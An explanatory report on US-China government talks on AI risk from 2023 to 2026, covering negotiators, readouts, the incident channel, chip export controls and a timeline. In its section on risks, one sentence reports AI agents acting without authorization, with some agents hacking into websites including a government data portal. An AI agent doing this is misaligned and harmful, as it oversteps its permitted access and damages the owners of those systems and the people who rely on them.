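# US-China government talks on AI risk: who negotiates and what the choice of negotiators signals

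## What the talks are and how they are organised

The United States and China hold official talks on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), which grew out of the meetings between Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in 2026. In Beijing in May, the two leaders agreed that their governments should discuss AI. In Washington in September, they set up a named dialogue and promised a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Biden administration officials had met Chinese counterparts on AI risk once before, in Geneva in May 2024.

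Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, leads the talks for the United States, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, leads them for China. Both men also run the trade negotiations. People's Daily's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2025) gives He's role as "Chinese lead person for China-U.S. economic and trade affairs", with no mention of AI. Bessent and He lead the AI dialogue in practice, but neither government's list of results from the September summit names a head for it. Both took part in the talks in New York on 20 September when, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*, the two sides agreed to create the dialogue.

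Some of what the governments have announced does not exist yet, most clearly the incident channel. In mid-November, The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* still described the channel as an idea that the leaders would try to advance, and the public texts do not define an "incident". Exchanging good practice on testing advanced models before release was also still a plan on 10 November, when Bessent said in a speech that both sides expected to do it (HeadTopics, *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks*, 2026).

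It is unclear whether the dialogue has held a meeting of its own. Both governments promised another exchange in November. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) took this to mean the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The leaders met there on 19 November, and Bessent afterwards made one new claim, that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI.

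### The levels at which governments talk

Leaders can create a forum, order reluctant ministries to join it and trade concessions on one subject for concessions on another, such as tariffs for minerals. But they have little time, so their agreements on technical subjects are often only a sentence or two long. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written ahead of the new dialogue, called this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached.

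Ministers and vice premiers prepare what the leaders will approve. In New York, Bessent and He worked alongside the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, and China's top trade negotiator, Li Chenggang. The White House announced the dialogue five days later. A minister can commit his own department, but he needs the president or a colleague to commit another. This matters for AI because the Commerce Department, not the Treasury, writes the American rules on chip sales. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent had spoken openly of differences with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over those rules, then played down the differences.

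Senior officials rank below the ministers and include heads of department, senior White House staff and special envoys. They can explain their government's position, probe the other side's and settle an agenda, but they need approval from their superiors to make a new commitment. The Geneva meeting took place at this level. According to the Chinese account, translated by Geopolitechs (2024), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, a director-general of the Chinese foreign ministry chaired it with an acting special envoy of the State Department and a White House official. The newsletter described the result as "very limited consensus", with no agreement.

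China has used the same rank elsewhere. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists a British director and Sun Xiaobo, then head of the ministry's arms control department, as co-chairs. Sun has since become Coordinator for AI Affairs, the title given in his *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development* (2026). So China had an AI specialist of the usual rank available in 2026, but it gave the talks with Washington to a vice premier several ranks above him.

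At the working level, officials and technical experts draft texts and procedures. They cannot decide to create an incident channel, but they do decide most of what makes one usable, such as who answers, how fast, and what the first message must contain. For the 2024 talks, China brought in its science and industry ministries, its planning commission and its internet regulator as supporting agencies, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. In New York in September, Li said that a working group would continue the next day.

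In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend a permanent body, which would go well beyond a few days of drafting before a summit. Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea. They argue that such talks last when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and each side gets a practical benefit.

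Scholars, think-tank staff and retired officers also meet in what diplomats call Track Two talks, where they have no authority to commit their governments. Tsinghua CISS, the security studies centre of Tsinghua University in Beijing, sees these talks as a way to keep up discussion of risk assessment and crisis decisions, so that officials have some expert consensus to draw on later. For example, in a non-binding text of October 2025 from the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2025), an American non-profit, participants from both countries recognised that AI poses systemic risks "that no single country can address alone".

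### Readouts, fact sheets, joint statements and agreements

A readout is one government's summary of a meeting. The other side has not approved it and may publish a different one. A fact sheet is also one-sided, but it lists results instead of recounting the conversation, and it is usually aimed at a home audience. A joint statement is a single text that the two governments negotiate word by word and both publish. The best-known American-Chinese example is the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, in which both sides accepted even the wording of their disagreements. A signed agreement, such as the "Phase One" trade deal of January 2020, goes further because it sets out obligations and named officials sign it. A memorandum of understanding is also signed but usually has no legal force.

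Nearly everything publicly known about the 2026 talks comes from readouts, fact sheets and officials' comments to reporters. The readouts and fact sheets can mislead by omission. Focus Taiwan's *White House fact sheet omits Taiwan in Xi-Trump talks* (2026) notes that the American fact sheet on the September summit leaves out Taiwan, while the Chinese readout includes it. Fox News (2026) had reported the same contrast after the Beijing summit in May. The Chinese side also leaves things out. The American fact sheet says Trump advocated arms control negotiations among the United States, Russia and China, which the Chinese list of results does not mention.

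The two September documents agree unusually closely on AI. The American one is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which Tulsa Today reprinted as *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese one is the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). Both describe a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and promise a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Because the phrases match, officials had probably agreed on the wording beforehand. That makes the September commitments firmer than a claim by one side, but weaker than a joint statement. The documents use completely different terms for the technology and differ slightly on the date of the next exchange, which was due "by" November in the American text and "in" November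 in the Chinese one.

The evidence for the Shenzhen understanding is thinner. Bessent described it in a television interview on 20 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, in which Xi tells Trump that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". That is one leader's proposal, and it does not mention the armed forces.

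Nobody involved seems to expect a treaty. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told reporters before Shenzhen that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, backed dialogue but wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The talks are more likely to produce matching statements by the two governments, but China-US Focus noted after the Geneva meeting that neither side has a good way to verify or enforce such statements.

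### The risks under discussion, and the chips

Three kinds of risk recur in what officials and reporters say about the talks.

- Misuse by non-state actors: criminals or terrorists could use a powerful model to break into infrastructure or to help build a biological weapon.
- AI agents acting without authorization: an agent is a system that carries out tasks online by itself, and some of the American company OpenAI's agents have already hacked into websites, among them an Australian government data portal.
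- Military use: a commander might leave a decision to an AI system that a person ought to make.

Misuse looks like the easiest place to start, because neither government wants third parties to have such tools. Bessent put it first when he described the purpose of the talks in the spring, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China, and a second paper from Tsinghua CISS calls it perhaps the most promising area for early cooperation. Runaway agents are a harder diplomatic problem. The researcher Christopher LaRoche has written that if they got into Chinese or American infrastructure, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack.

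The United States tries to limit China's supply of AI technology mainly through export controls, which require a licence for selling certain goods abroad or forbid the sale. Since October 2022 the Commerce Department has applied them to the advanced chips needed to train and run large AI models, and to the machines that make those chips, in order to slow China's progress on national security grounds. The most advanced chip that Chinese buyers can get under licence is the H200, a second-tier product of the American chip designer Nvidia. On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the department tightened the rules again and extended them to computing power that Chinese customers rent remotely in data centres outside China. Greer said in September that export controls were not on the agenda when the two sides discussed AI.

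### Two names for one dialogue

Washington calls the talks the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue and Beijing calls them the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. On 20 September Bessent was still telling reporters that the new forum would be the "US-China AI dialogue". Two days later Trump announced that his administration would say "super intelligence" in official communications, because he thought "artificial" made the intelligence sound fake.

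The White House then went further, claiming in a fact sheet that the two leaders "agreed to use the term" super intelligence rather than artificial intelligence. Trump claimed less in his own post after the talks, writing that Xi "seemed to like" the new name, as quoted in The Straits Times' *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI*.

On 26 September, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson responded that China "respects their choice of the term", meaning the Americans' choice, and "attaches importance to the position of the U.S. side", according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). This neither confirms nor denies that Xi agreed to anything, but "their choice" implies that the term was an American decision. The spokesperson also said that the parties could talk further "to seek consensus", which suggests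 the question is not settled. The ministry's list of summit results, published the same day, uses "AI" throughout. On this evidence, China has agreed not to object when Americans say "super intelligence" but has not adopted the term itself.

The difference could have some practical effect. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than people at almost everything. Under that definition, a channel for "SI incidents" would cover nothing that has happened so far. Both governments evidently mean ordinary AI, and the officials who draft the channel's rules will have to say so.

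### Timeline

The talks have had one long gap. In August 2024 a Chinese press release pointed to a second round of AI talks, as Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* (2024) noted, but that round never took place, and the arrangement ended with the change of American president. Trade officials took the lead in 2025. The truce described in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) dealt with tariffs, rare earths and fentanyl. AI returned to the official agenda in May 2026, when Beijing confirmed that the governments would talk, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). A communication channel for AI incidents is still only a plan, which both leaders confirmed in September, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*.

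| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 November 2023 | Biden and Xi, meeting at Woodside, California, agree to government talks on AI |
| 14 May 2024 | Senior officials hold the first official round in Geneva |
| 27–28 August 2024 | US National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan and China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, meet in Beijing; China signals a second AI round |
| 16 November 2024 | Biden and Xi, in Lima, affirm human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
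| 20 January 2025 | Trump takes office; the Geneva channel lapses |
| 30 October 2025 | Trump and Xi meet in Busan, South Korea, and reach a trade truce |
| 13–15 May 2026 | Trump visits Beijing; the leaders agree that their governments will talk about AI |
| 19 May 2026 | China's foreign ministry confirms the agreement in public |
| 20 September 2026 | Bessent and He, in New York, agree to set up a dialogue; Washington proposes a notification mechanism |
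| 22 September 2026 | Trump announces the switch to "super intelligence" |
| 23–25 September 2026 | Xi visits Washington; the two sides establish the dialogue and agree to create an incident channel |
| 10 November 2026 | Bessent sets out the aims of the dialogue in a speech in New York |
| 16 November 2026 | The Commerce Department tightens its limits on chips and remote access |
| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen; Bessent reports an understanding on military AI the next day |
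| Mid-December 2026 | Trump and Xi expect to meet at the G20 summit in Miami, their fourth meeting of the year |

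## The first official round, Geneva 2024

### From Woodside to Geneva

Biden and Xi first committed their governments to talks on AI on 15 November 2023, at an estate in Woodside, California. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) covers the commitment in one sentence, which says the leaders saw a need to address "the risks of advanced AI systems" and improve safety through government talks. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023) lists the commitment more briefly, as "China-U.S. government talks on AI", beside a working group on illegal drugs and without mentioning risk or safety. It reports that Xi described AI as a field of common interest, like climate change, and complained that American export controls, investment screening and sanctions were depriving the Chinese people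 of their right to development.

Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment (2023), a think tank in Washington, called the agreement modest and noted that its form and content remained unclear. Chinese researchers soon suggested topics. A group at Tsinghua University, whose article CSIS published in English as *What Topics Can Be Discussed in the China-U.S. Artificial Intelligence Dialogue*, saw some agreement on basic principles for military AI but expected more from talks on AI's social effects and its use against crime and terrorism. The American side wanted to discuss the dangers of the most advanced systems instead.

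Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security advisor, and Wang Yi, who ran both the foreign ministry and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office, handled the preparations. They met in Bangkok on 26 and 27 January 2024. According to the White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan’s Meeting with Chinese Communist Party* (2024), they discussed steps towards holding an AI dialogue in the spring. The Chinese foreign ministry's summary, *Wang Yi Holds Meetings with U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2024), went further and promised the first meeting of a "dialogue mechanism", which implies a series.

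In the White House's *Background Press Call on APNSA Jake Sullivan's Meeting with Foreign Minister Wang* (2024), an American official said that the AI talks had no date yet and that Sullivan had told Wang the United States would keep restricting a narrow band of advanced technologies with military uses. The two sides welcomed further discussion of that subject in "economic channels", meaning the Treasury and Commerce secretaries and their Chinese counterparts. The Biden administration was keeping chips and AI risk apart by giving them to different officials, whereas in 2026 Bessent leads on both trade and AI.

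The drugs working group, which the leaders had agreed on at the same summit, started on 30 January, eleven weeks after Woodside. The AI talks took six months to begin. One likely reason is that China had already acted on drugs. It had sent its chemical companies a notice about trafficking in drug ingredients, and the official on the press call said that it had shut some of them down. Neither government had taken a comparable first step on AI.

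Biden and Xi reviewed the plans by phone on 2 April. In Beijing on 26 April, Wang and the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, announced the meeting. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach five-point consensus at Beijing meeting* (2024) lists it as one of the five points. Blinken told reporters that the two sides would share their views on "the risks and safety concerns around advanced AI", according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China to launch AI dialogue ‘in the coming weeks’*.

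The Chinese agenda was wider. Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) reports that on 13 May, the day before the meeting, the foreign ministry listed technological risks, global governance and "other issues of respective concern". The last item left room for export controls. American officials also had their own concerns, telling reporters that they would raise Beijing's use of AI and its possible effect on American security, according to NY1's *U.S., China to hold meeting on artificial intelligence as officials express concerns* (2024).

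American officials also kept expectations low. Han (2024), in *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on ‘risks’*, reported for the South China Morning Post that the delegations would compare how each country defined "risk" and "safety", and that one official expected no joint statement. CNBC Africa's *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks* reported that American policies would not be up for negotiation. The Americans had therefore already ruled out any relief from export controls that Chinese officials might have hoped to win in Geneva.

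### Who sat in the room

Tarun Chhabra and Seth Center led the American delegation, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024). Chhabra was senior director for technology and national security on the National Security Council (NSC), the White House foreign policy staff under Sullivan. Center was the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology. The Commerce Department also sent officials.

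Neither the White House nor the English account on the Chinese government's website, CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), named the head of the Chinese delegation. The Chinese foreign ministry's Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs published a fuller account on WeChat. As translated in Geopolitechs' *China's readout*, it lists the department's director-general, Yang Tao, as co-chair with Center and Chhabra. The state-run newspaper Global Times also named Yang, citing the ministry, in *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024).

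The two governments agree on which Chinese agencies attended. Four domestic agencies, responsible for science, industry, planning and the internet, supported the foreign ministry. The Party's Central Foreign Affairs Office, which Wang directed, also sent someone, so Sullivan and Wang, who had arranged the meeting, each had staff in the room.

Neither list includes a defence ministry. This limited what the meeting could do about military AI, even though the State Department had been pressing China to declare that only humans would decide to use nuclear weapons. An American official who was asked beforehand whether that question would take priority promised only a discussion of "the full range of risks". Biden and Xi themselves agreed in Lima six months later that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

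The lists also do not identify which Commerce Department offices took part. The department housed both the bureau that writes the chip export rules and the new US AI Safety Institute, which tested advanced models. The readouts therefore leave unclear how much technical knowledge the Americans brought.

### Two readouts and no joint text

Each government published its own summary on 15 May. The table compares the two, using the official English version where it exists. "PRC" stands for the People's Republic of China.

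| | American readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | "Candid and constructive" | "In-depth, professional and constructive" |
| Subject | AI safety and risk management | AI risks, global governance, and AI in economic and social development |
| International rules | A global consensus on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI | A global framework, with the United Nations as the main channel |
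| Complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" | American "restrictions and repression" in AI |
| Left out | Export controls | Chinese misuse of AI |
| Next step | Keep lines of communication open | Carry out what the presidents agreed in San Francisco |

Each government reported its own complaint and left out the other's. The American text did not mention chips, and the Chinese text did not mention any American accusation against China. The White House did not explain what it meant by misuse of AI by China. The Associated Press led with both complaints in its report, which PBS published as *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China*.

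The governments were closer on other points. Both wanted AI to help economic development, and both wanted some kind of international agreement on it, but they differed on where to start. The American phrases about trustworthy AI and sustainable development follow a UN General Assembly resolution that the United States had sponsored that March, so Washington was asking China to build on a text the Americans had drafted. China preferred to give the United Nations the central role in writing the rules. According to the Chinese readout, but not the American one, the two sides agreed that AI brings both opportunities and risks, which few people would dispute.

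The meeting ended with no decisions or joint statement, which *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (China-US Focus, 2024) said was "as expected". Since American officials had ruled out a joint statement in advance, its absence is weak evidence that the meeting went badly. But it probably made a second meeting harder to arrange. The officials left Geneva without a common list of tasks, a working group or a date to meet again, so anything further depended on Sullivan and Wang taking up the issue again.

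### The second round that never met

Geopolitechs' *A few thoughts*, written soon after the meeting, called another round likely because both governments had stressed that they wanted to keep talking.

Sullivan and Wang discussed AI again when they met near Beijing on 27 and 28 August. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024), they agreed on a video call between regional military commanders and on a second round of AI talks "at an appropriate time". The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting with Chinese Communist Party* (2024) also mentions plans for the commanders' call in the near future. On AI, it mentions only "progress and next steps" on safety and risk, not a second round of talks.

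The commanders spoke in September, but the AI officials never met again. The difference in wording may have been an early sign of that outcome, because the White House had a plan for the call and apparently none for another AI round. It could also be an accident of drafting, since the Chinese phrase does not commit anyone to a date and the White House never publicly contradicted it.

Trump took office in January 2025, and the official talks stayed dormant all year. At Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai, a scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, called for the two governments to revive them, according to *China, US launch AI dialogue* in the newsletter AI Safety in China. The Geneva meeting was still the most recent official US-China meeting on AI when Xiao (2026), in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设*, looked ahead to the new dialogue that September.

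### Three explanations

According to Scott Singer, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, the Americans brought technical experts to Geneva to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted (*Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, 2026). He adds that China has since invested more in AI safety, so concern about extreme risks is "no longer one-sided".

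The delegation lists support only part of Singer's account. A diplomat did lead the Chinese side, but his delegation also included officials from four domestic agencies responsible for technology or industry, among them the internet regulator, which oversees chatbots. On the American side, Chhabra and Center worked on technology policy, not model testing. The lists name only agencies and leaders, so either side may also have included engineers. Singer's account may well be right about what each delegation wanted to discuss, and the readouts fit it.

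Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* partly disagrees. It attributes the channel's collapse mainly to its reliance on "generalist diplomatic and NSC channels" rather than bodies with technical capacity and authority over advanced models, which implies that the American delegation was not technical enough either. Specialist bodies may last longer, since the AI Safety Institute survived the change of president under a new name, while Center's position at the State Department did not. But a new administration that did not want to talk to China about AI could just as easily have told a technical institute to stop the talks.

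Chinese anger at export controls is the best-supported explanation, at least for what China cared about. Xi complained about them at Woodside. Wang said in Bangkok that countries must not use security concerns to hold back the development of others, and in August he urged Washington to end its "suppression" of Chinese science and technology. Biden and Sullivan replied in nearly the same words each time that the United States would keep stopping others from using its advanced technology against it.

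Yet China kept agreeing to meet. The ministry's August summary includes both Wang's complaint and the promise of a second round. In July 2024 Beijing broke off talks on nuclear arms control over American arms sales to Taiwan, but it did not break off the AI talks. So the controls do not explain the missing round very well, unless China was happy to agree to a meeting and then leave it without a date.

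The US chip controls may explain why neither side hurried to meet again. The obvious bargain was "chips for safety", Singer's term for a deal in which Washington would ease its controls and China would promise stronger safety measures. The Biden administration would not consider that, and Singer thinks the present administration should refuse it too. Without such a deal, China could expect a second meeting to go much like the first, with the Americans raising concerns about risk and China's complaint about the controls going unanswered. In *Managing the Sino-American AI Race*, published by Project Syndicate in August 2024, the legal scholar Karman Lucero predicted that official talks would keep meeting political and institutional limits, and he expected more from unofficial contacts between experts.

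The American election best explains the timing. The first round took six months to arrange after the leaders agreed to it. At that pace, a round agreed in late August 2024 would have met in late February 2025, a month after Trump took office. Meeting sooner would have required faster arrangements, and the US administration, in its last months, could not guarantee that it would still be in office to carry out anything agreed. China may also have preferred to wait for the election result, although its public statements do not show this.

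The most plausible explanation for the lack of a second round is that the talks had produced too little for either side to rush, and that the change of president then removed the American officials who had been running them. The election alone does not fully explain it, because the Biden administration had nearly six months between Geneva and the vote and held no second round. If both governments had valued the talks highly, they would probably have met again in that time.

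### What the choice of officials suggested

The officials ranked too low to make new commitments, which suggested that the two sides would only exchange views, and they did. The meeting is weak evidence that rank predicts what talks will produce, because both governments had already decided that they wanted no formal results and could choose their officials accordingly.

The negotiators' home agencies were more revealing. Yang's department manages relations with the United States and has no particular responsibility for technology. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, its arms control department handled the talks with Britain a year later, with support from the same four domestic agencies. The ministry may have moved AI to that department in the meantime, but its choice for Geneva suggests that Beijing saw the meeting partly as another part of its difficult relationship with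 Washington. China's complaint about American restrictions supports this interpretation. Chhabra's post suggests that Washington saw AI as a national security problem, which fits its decision to raise Chinese misuse of the technology in a meeting about safety.

Their posts also suggested that the talks might not last. Chhabra served on the president's personal staff and Center was filling an envoy's post temporarily, so neither had the backing of an institution that was bound to continue the work after an election. A week after Geneva, RSIS (2024), a school of international affairs in Singapore, warned that a Trump administration might suspend the talks.

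## What the leaders agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and Bessent and He met in New York a few days before the Washington summit. All four meetings dealt with AI, but only the Washington summit produced matching texts from the two governments. For the other three, the public record consists mostly of what one side told reporters.

| Meeting | What Washington announced on AI | What Beijing announced on AI |
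|---|---|---|
| Beijing, 14–15 May | Talks and a "protocol" on best practices (television interview) | A dialogue between the governments (spokesperson's answer on 19 May) |
| New York, 20 September | A new dialogue and a proposed warning mechanism (remarks to reporters) | AI exchanges during trade consultations (state news report) |
| Washington, 24–25 September | The SI Dialogue, another exchange by November, an incident channel (fact sheet) | The AI Dialogue, another exchange in November, an incident channel (list of eight results) |
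| Shenzhen, 19 November | "Joint guardrails" and human involvement in military decisions (spoken remarks) | Xi's call for coordination on safety and for human control (state news report) |

### Beijing: talks and a "protocol"

Bessent announced the talks on 14 May, while Trump was still in Beijing. He told CNBC that "the two AI superpowers are gonna start talking" and would set up a protocol on best practices (Avcioglu, 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*). The protocol was meant to keep advanced models away from non-state actors.

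A protocol is normally a text that sets out agreed rules or procedures, which is much more than a promise to meet. Bessent did not explain who would write it or what it would contain, and the word does not appear in what the two governments published about AI in September. He may have meant only a plan for talks.

Beijing did not confirm the agreement until 19 May, when foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered a question at a daily briefing. He said the leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue between the two governments, according to Xinhua. He talked about promoting AI's development and improving its governance for the benefit of the whole world. He did not mention non-state actors or a protocol, although South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) describes misuse by terrorists and criminal gangs as a shared worry. The two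 governments had differed in much the same way before Geneva.

The two governments made more progress on trade than on AI in Beijing. They chartered a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment, standing bodies where officials can bargain over tariffs and market access. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* calls the boards "a management device" and points out that they do not cover the hardest questions, including AI, advanced chips and export controls. The title of the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 17 May presents the summit as a set of deals for American workers, farmers and industry.

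The White House made one concession on wording by adopting Xi's phrase about a constructive relationship of "strategic stability". The Asia Group's *Washington and Beijing Produce Divergent Readouts on Trump-Xi Summit* (2026) interprets this as a sign that the administration was reacting to Xi's framing. The phrase matters a little for AI because Beijing has since treated the AI talks as part of that wider relationship.

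An AI governance centre at Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) credited the summit with moving AI "into a more pragmatic framework" for strategic dialogue. That seems generous for May, when the governments had agreed to talk but had not yet created a forum.

### The summer: a wider American agenda

Reuters reported on 21 July that the two governments were planning AI talks for September. Four of its sources said Bessent would lead the American side, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Paul Triolo, a China technology specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, expected the officials to start by defining basic terms, such as "frontier AI model", meaning one of the most advanced models of its day.

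By then, the expected agenda included the protection of intellectual property, which Asia Times (2026) reported would be near the top, alongside the risks of frontier models. The two subjects fit together badly because terrorists with a powerful model threaten both countries, whereas American complaints about intellectual property are largely about China. Tensions over this kind of issue were already high. The Washington Examiner's report also mentions that the administration had pressed the American company Anthropic to disable two of its models worldwide after a hacking incident linked to China.

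Neither government mentioned intellectual property in what it published about the AI dialogue in September. American officials may have dropped the issue, or they may have raised it privately without reaching an agreement.

### New York: AI on the trade negotiators' table

Bessent and He talked about both trade and AI for about eight hours in New York on 20 September, a little over four months after the leaders' agreement in Beijing. The new talks started somewhat faster than those under the Biden administration, which began in Geneva six months after the leaders met in Woodside.

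Bessent focused on creating a channel for incidents, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). On the Chinese side, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) places the AI exchanges within consultations on economic and trade issues and calls them "candid, in-depth and constructive". The Trump administration's first AI exchange was therefore one item in a trade negotiation. Just before Xi arrived in Washington, the two sides also announced that they would extend their tariff truce.

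The negotiators agreed on the dialogue in New York, but the channel remained an American proposal until the summit. The Chinese negotiator may have needed Xi's approval for it, or both teams may have wanted to leave the leaders something to announce. The delay lasted only a few days, which suggests that Beijing had no serious objection to the idea.

### Washington: three sentences in each text

Before the summit, Trump wrote on social media that super intelligence would be a big topic, but said "I want to leave it exactly where it is". He added that this was China's position too. Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* contrasts this with Xi's statement during the visit that the two countries had the capability and the responsibility to develop AI for good and keep it under human control.

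The contrast is real but easy to overstate. Xi asked for human control, which is compatible with developing AI as fast as possible, and in May his spokesperson had wanted to promote its development. Two days after the summit results came out, Beijing described the dialogue as an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). So Trump may have been roughly right that neither government wanted to slow down, even if Xi would not have put it that way.

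Each government's list of results has three sentences on AI, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints one after the other. Apart from the name of the technology and the date of the next exchange, the main difference is the opening verb. The White House wrote that the two countries "established" the dialogue, while the Chinese version says they "agree on the establishment" of it, which could mean that some work remained. This may only be a translator's choice, but the looser Chinese wording is closer to the facts, since neither text names a head or members for the dialogue or sets a schedule beyond November.

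Both texts refer to the "next" exchange, which implies that one had already taken place, probably the New York talks. If so, the governments counted a conversation between trade teams as a session of the AI dialogue, which makes it harder to tell whether they kept their promise for November.

The leaders were far more specific about trade than about AI. China planned to import at least 10 million metric tons of American coal in 2027 and again in 2028, and each country was to give better tariff treatment to $30 billion of the other's goods. The coal imports can later be checked against the target. In the AI passage, only the November date can be checked in a similar way.

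AI is seventh in China's list of eight results, published by Xinhua, between cooperation against drugs and the loan of two giant pandas to Zoo Atlanta. The order is poor evidence of priorities, because officials often group results by ministry or put ceremonial items last. According to a line after the list, the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. China thus treated military communication and the AI incident channel as separate projects, probably for different officials.

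Neither document's AI passage mentions human control, although Xi had just spoken about it. The passages also do not mention model testing or non-state actors.

The summit brought no major breakthrough, but analysts considered the new working groups useful because they could keep disputes from escalating, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Trump showed little interest in going further. The day after Xi's visit, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

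### Bessent's November speech

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue's purpose on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. He credited the dialogue to Trump personally, saying that "we have begun that important work" at the president's direction, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The Russian state outlet's quotations match those in the Reuters report of the speech, published by The Straits Times as *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

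Bessent said the dialogue was meant to guard against risks that both countries face and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The second purpose was new. In May he had talked about keeping models away from third parties, a goal that Washington and Beijing share. Preventing misunderstanding concerns what the two governments might do to each other, for example if one mistook an accident for an attack.

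Besides the exchange on testing models, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare ways of keeping human judgment "firmly in command". Neither item was in the September texts, and Beijing had not publicly agreed to either. He then warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries, whose interests and methods would not always converge.

### Shenzhen: guardrails without a text

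Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its limits on chips and remote computing. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the two held hands and hugged briefly, but that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved.

The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi asks for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control. The account attributes no remark about AI to Trump and mentions neither the dialogue nor the incident channel. It records an agreement to draw up an action plan for the "strategic stability" relationship. That plan might one day include AI.

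American officials described a larger result. On 20 November Trump told reporters at the White House that he and Xi had agreed to set up "some joint guardrails". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that he gave no details of what they would contain, their timing or how they would apply in the two countries. The same day, Bessent reported the understanding on human involvement in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that it appeared in no written statement after the talks. More than a week after the meeting, TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government had explained how it would work.

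Trump's remarks that week seem contradictory. In Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, and a Euronews headline contrasted him with Xi: *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). But Frudd's *Bessent* (2026) reports that Trump also told Fox News that he and Xi "both want regulations, moderate regulations for safety purposes". He said the regulations must not destroy "trillions of dollars of value".

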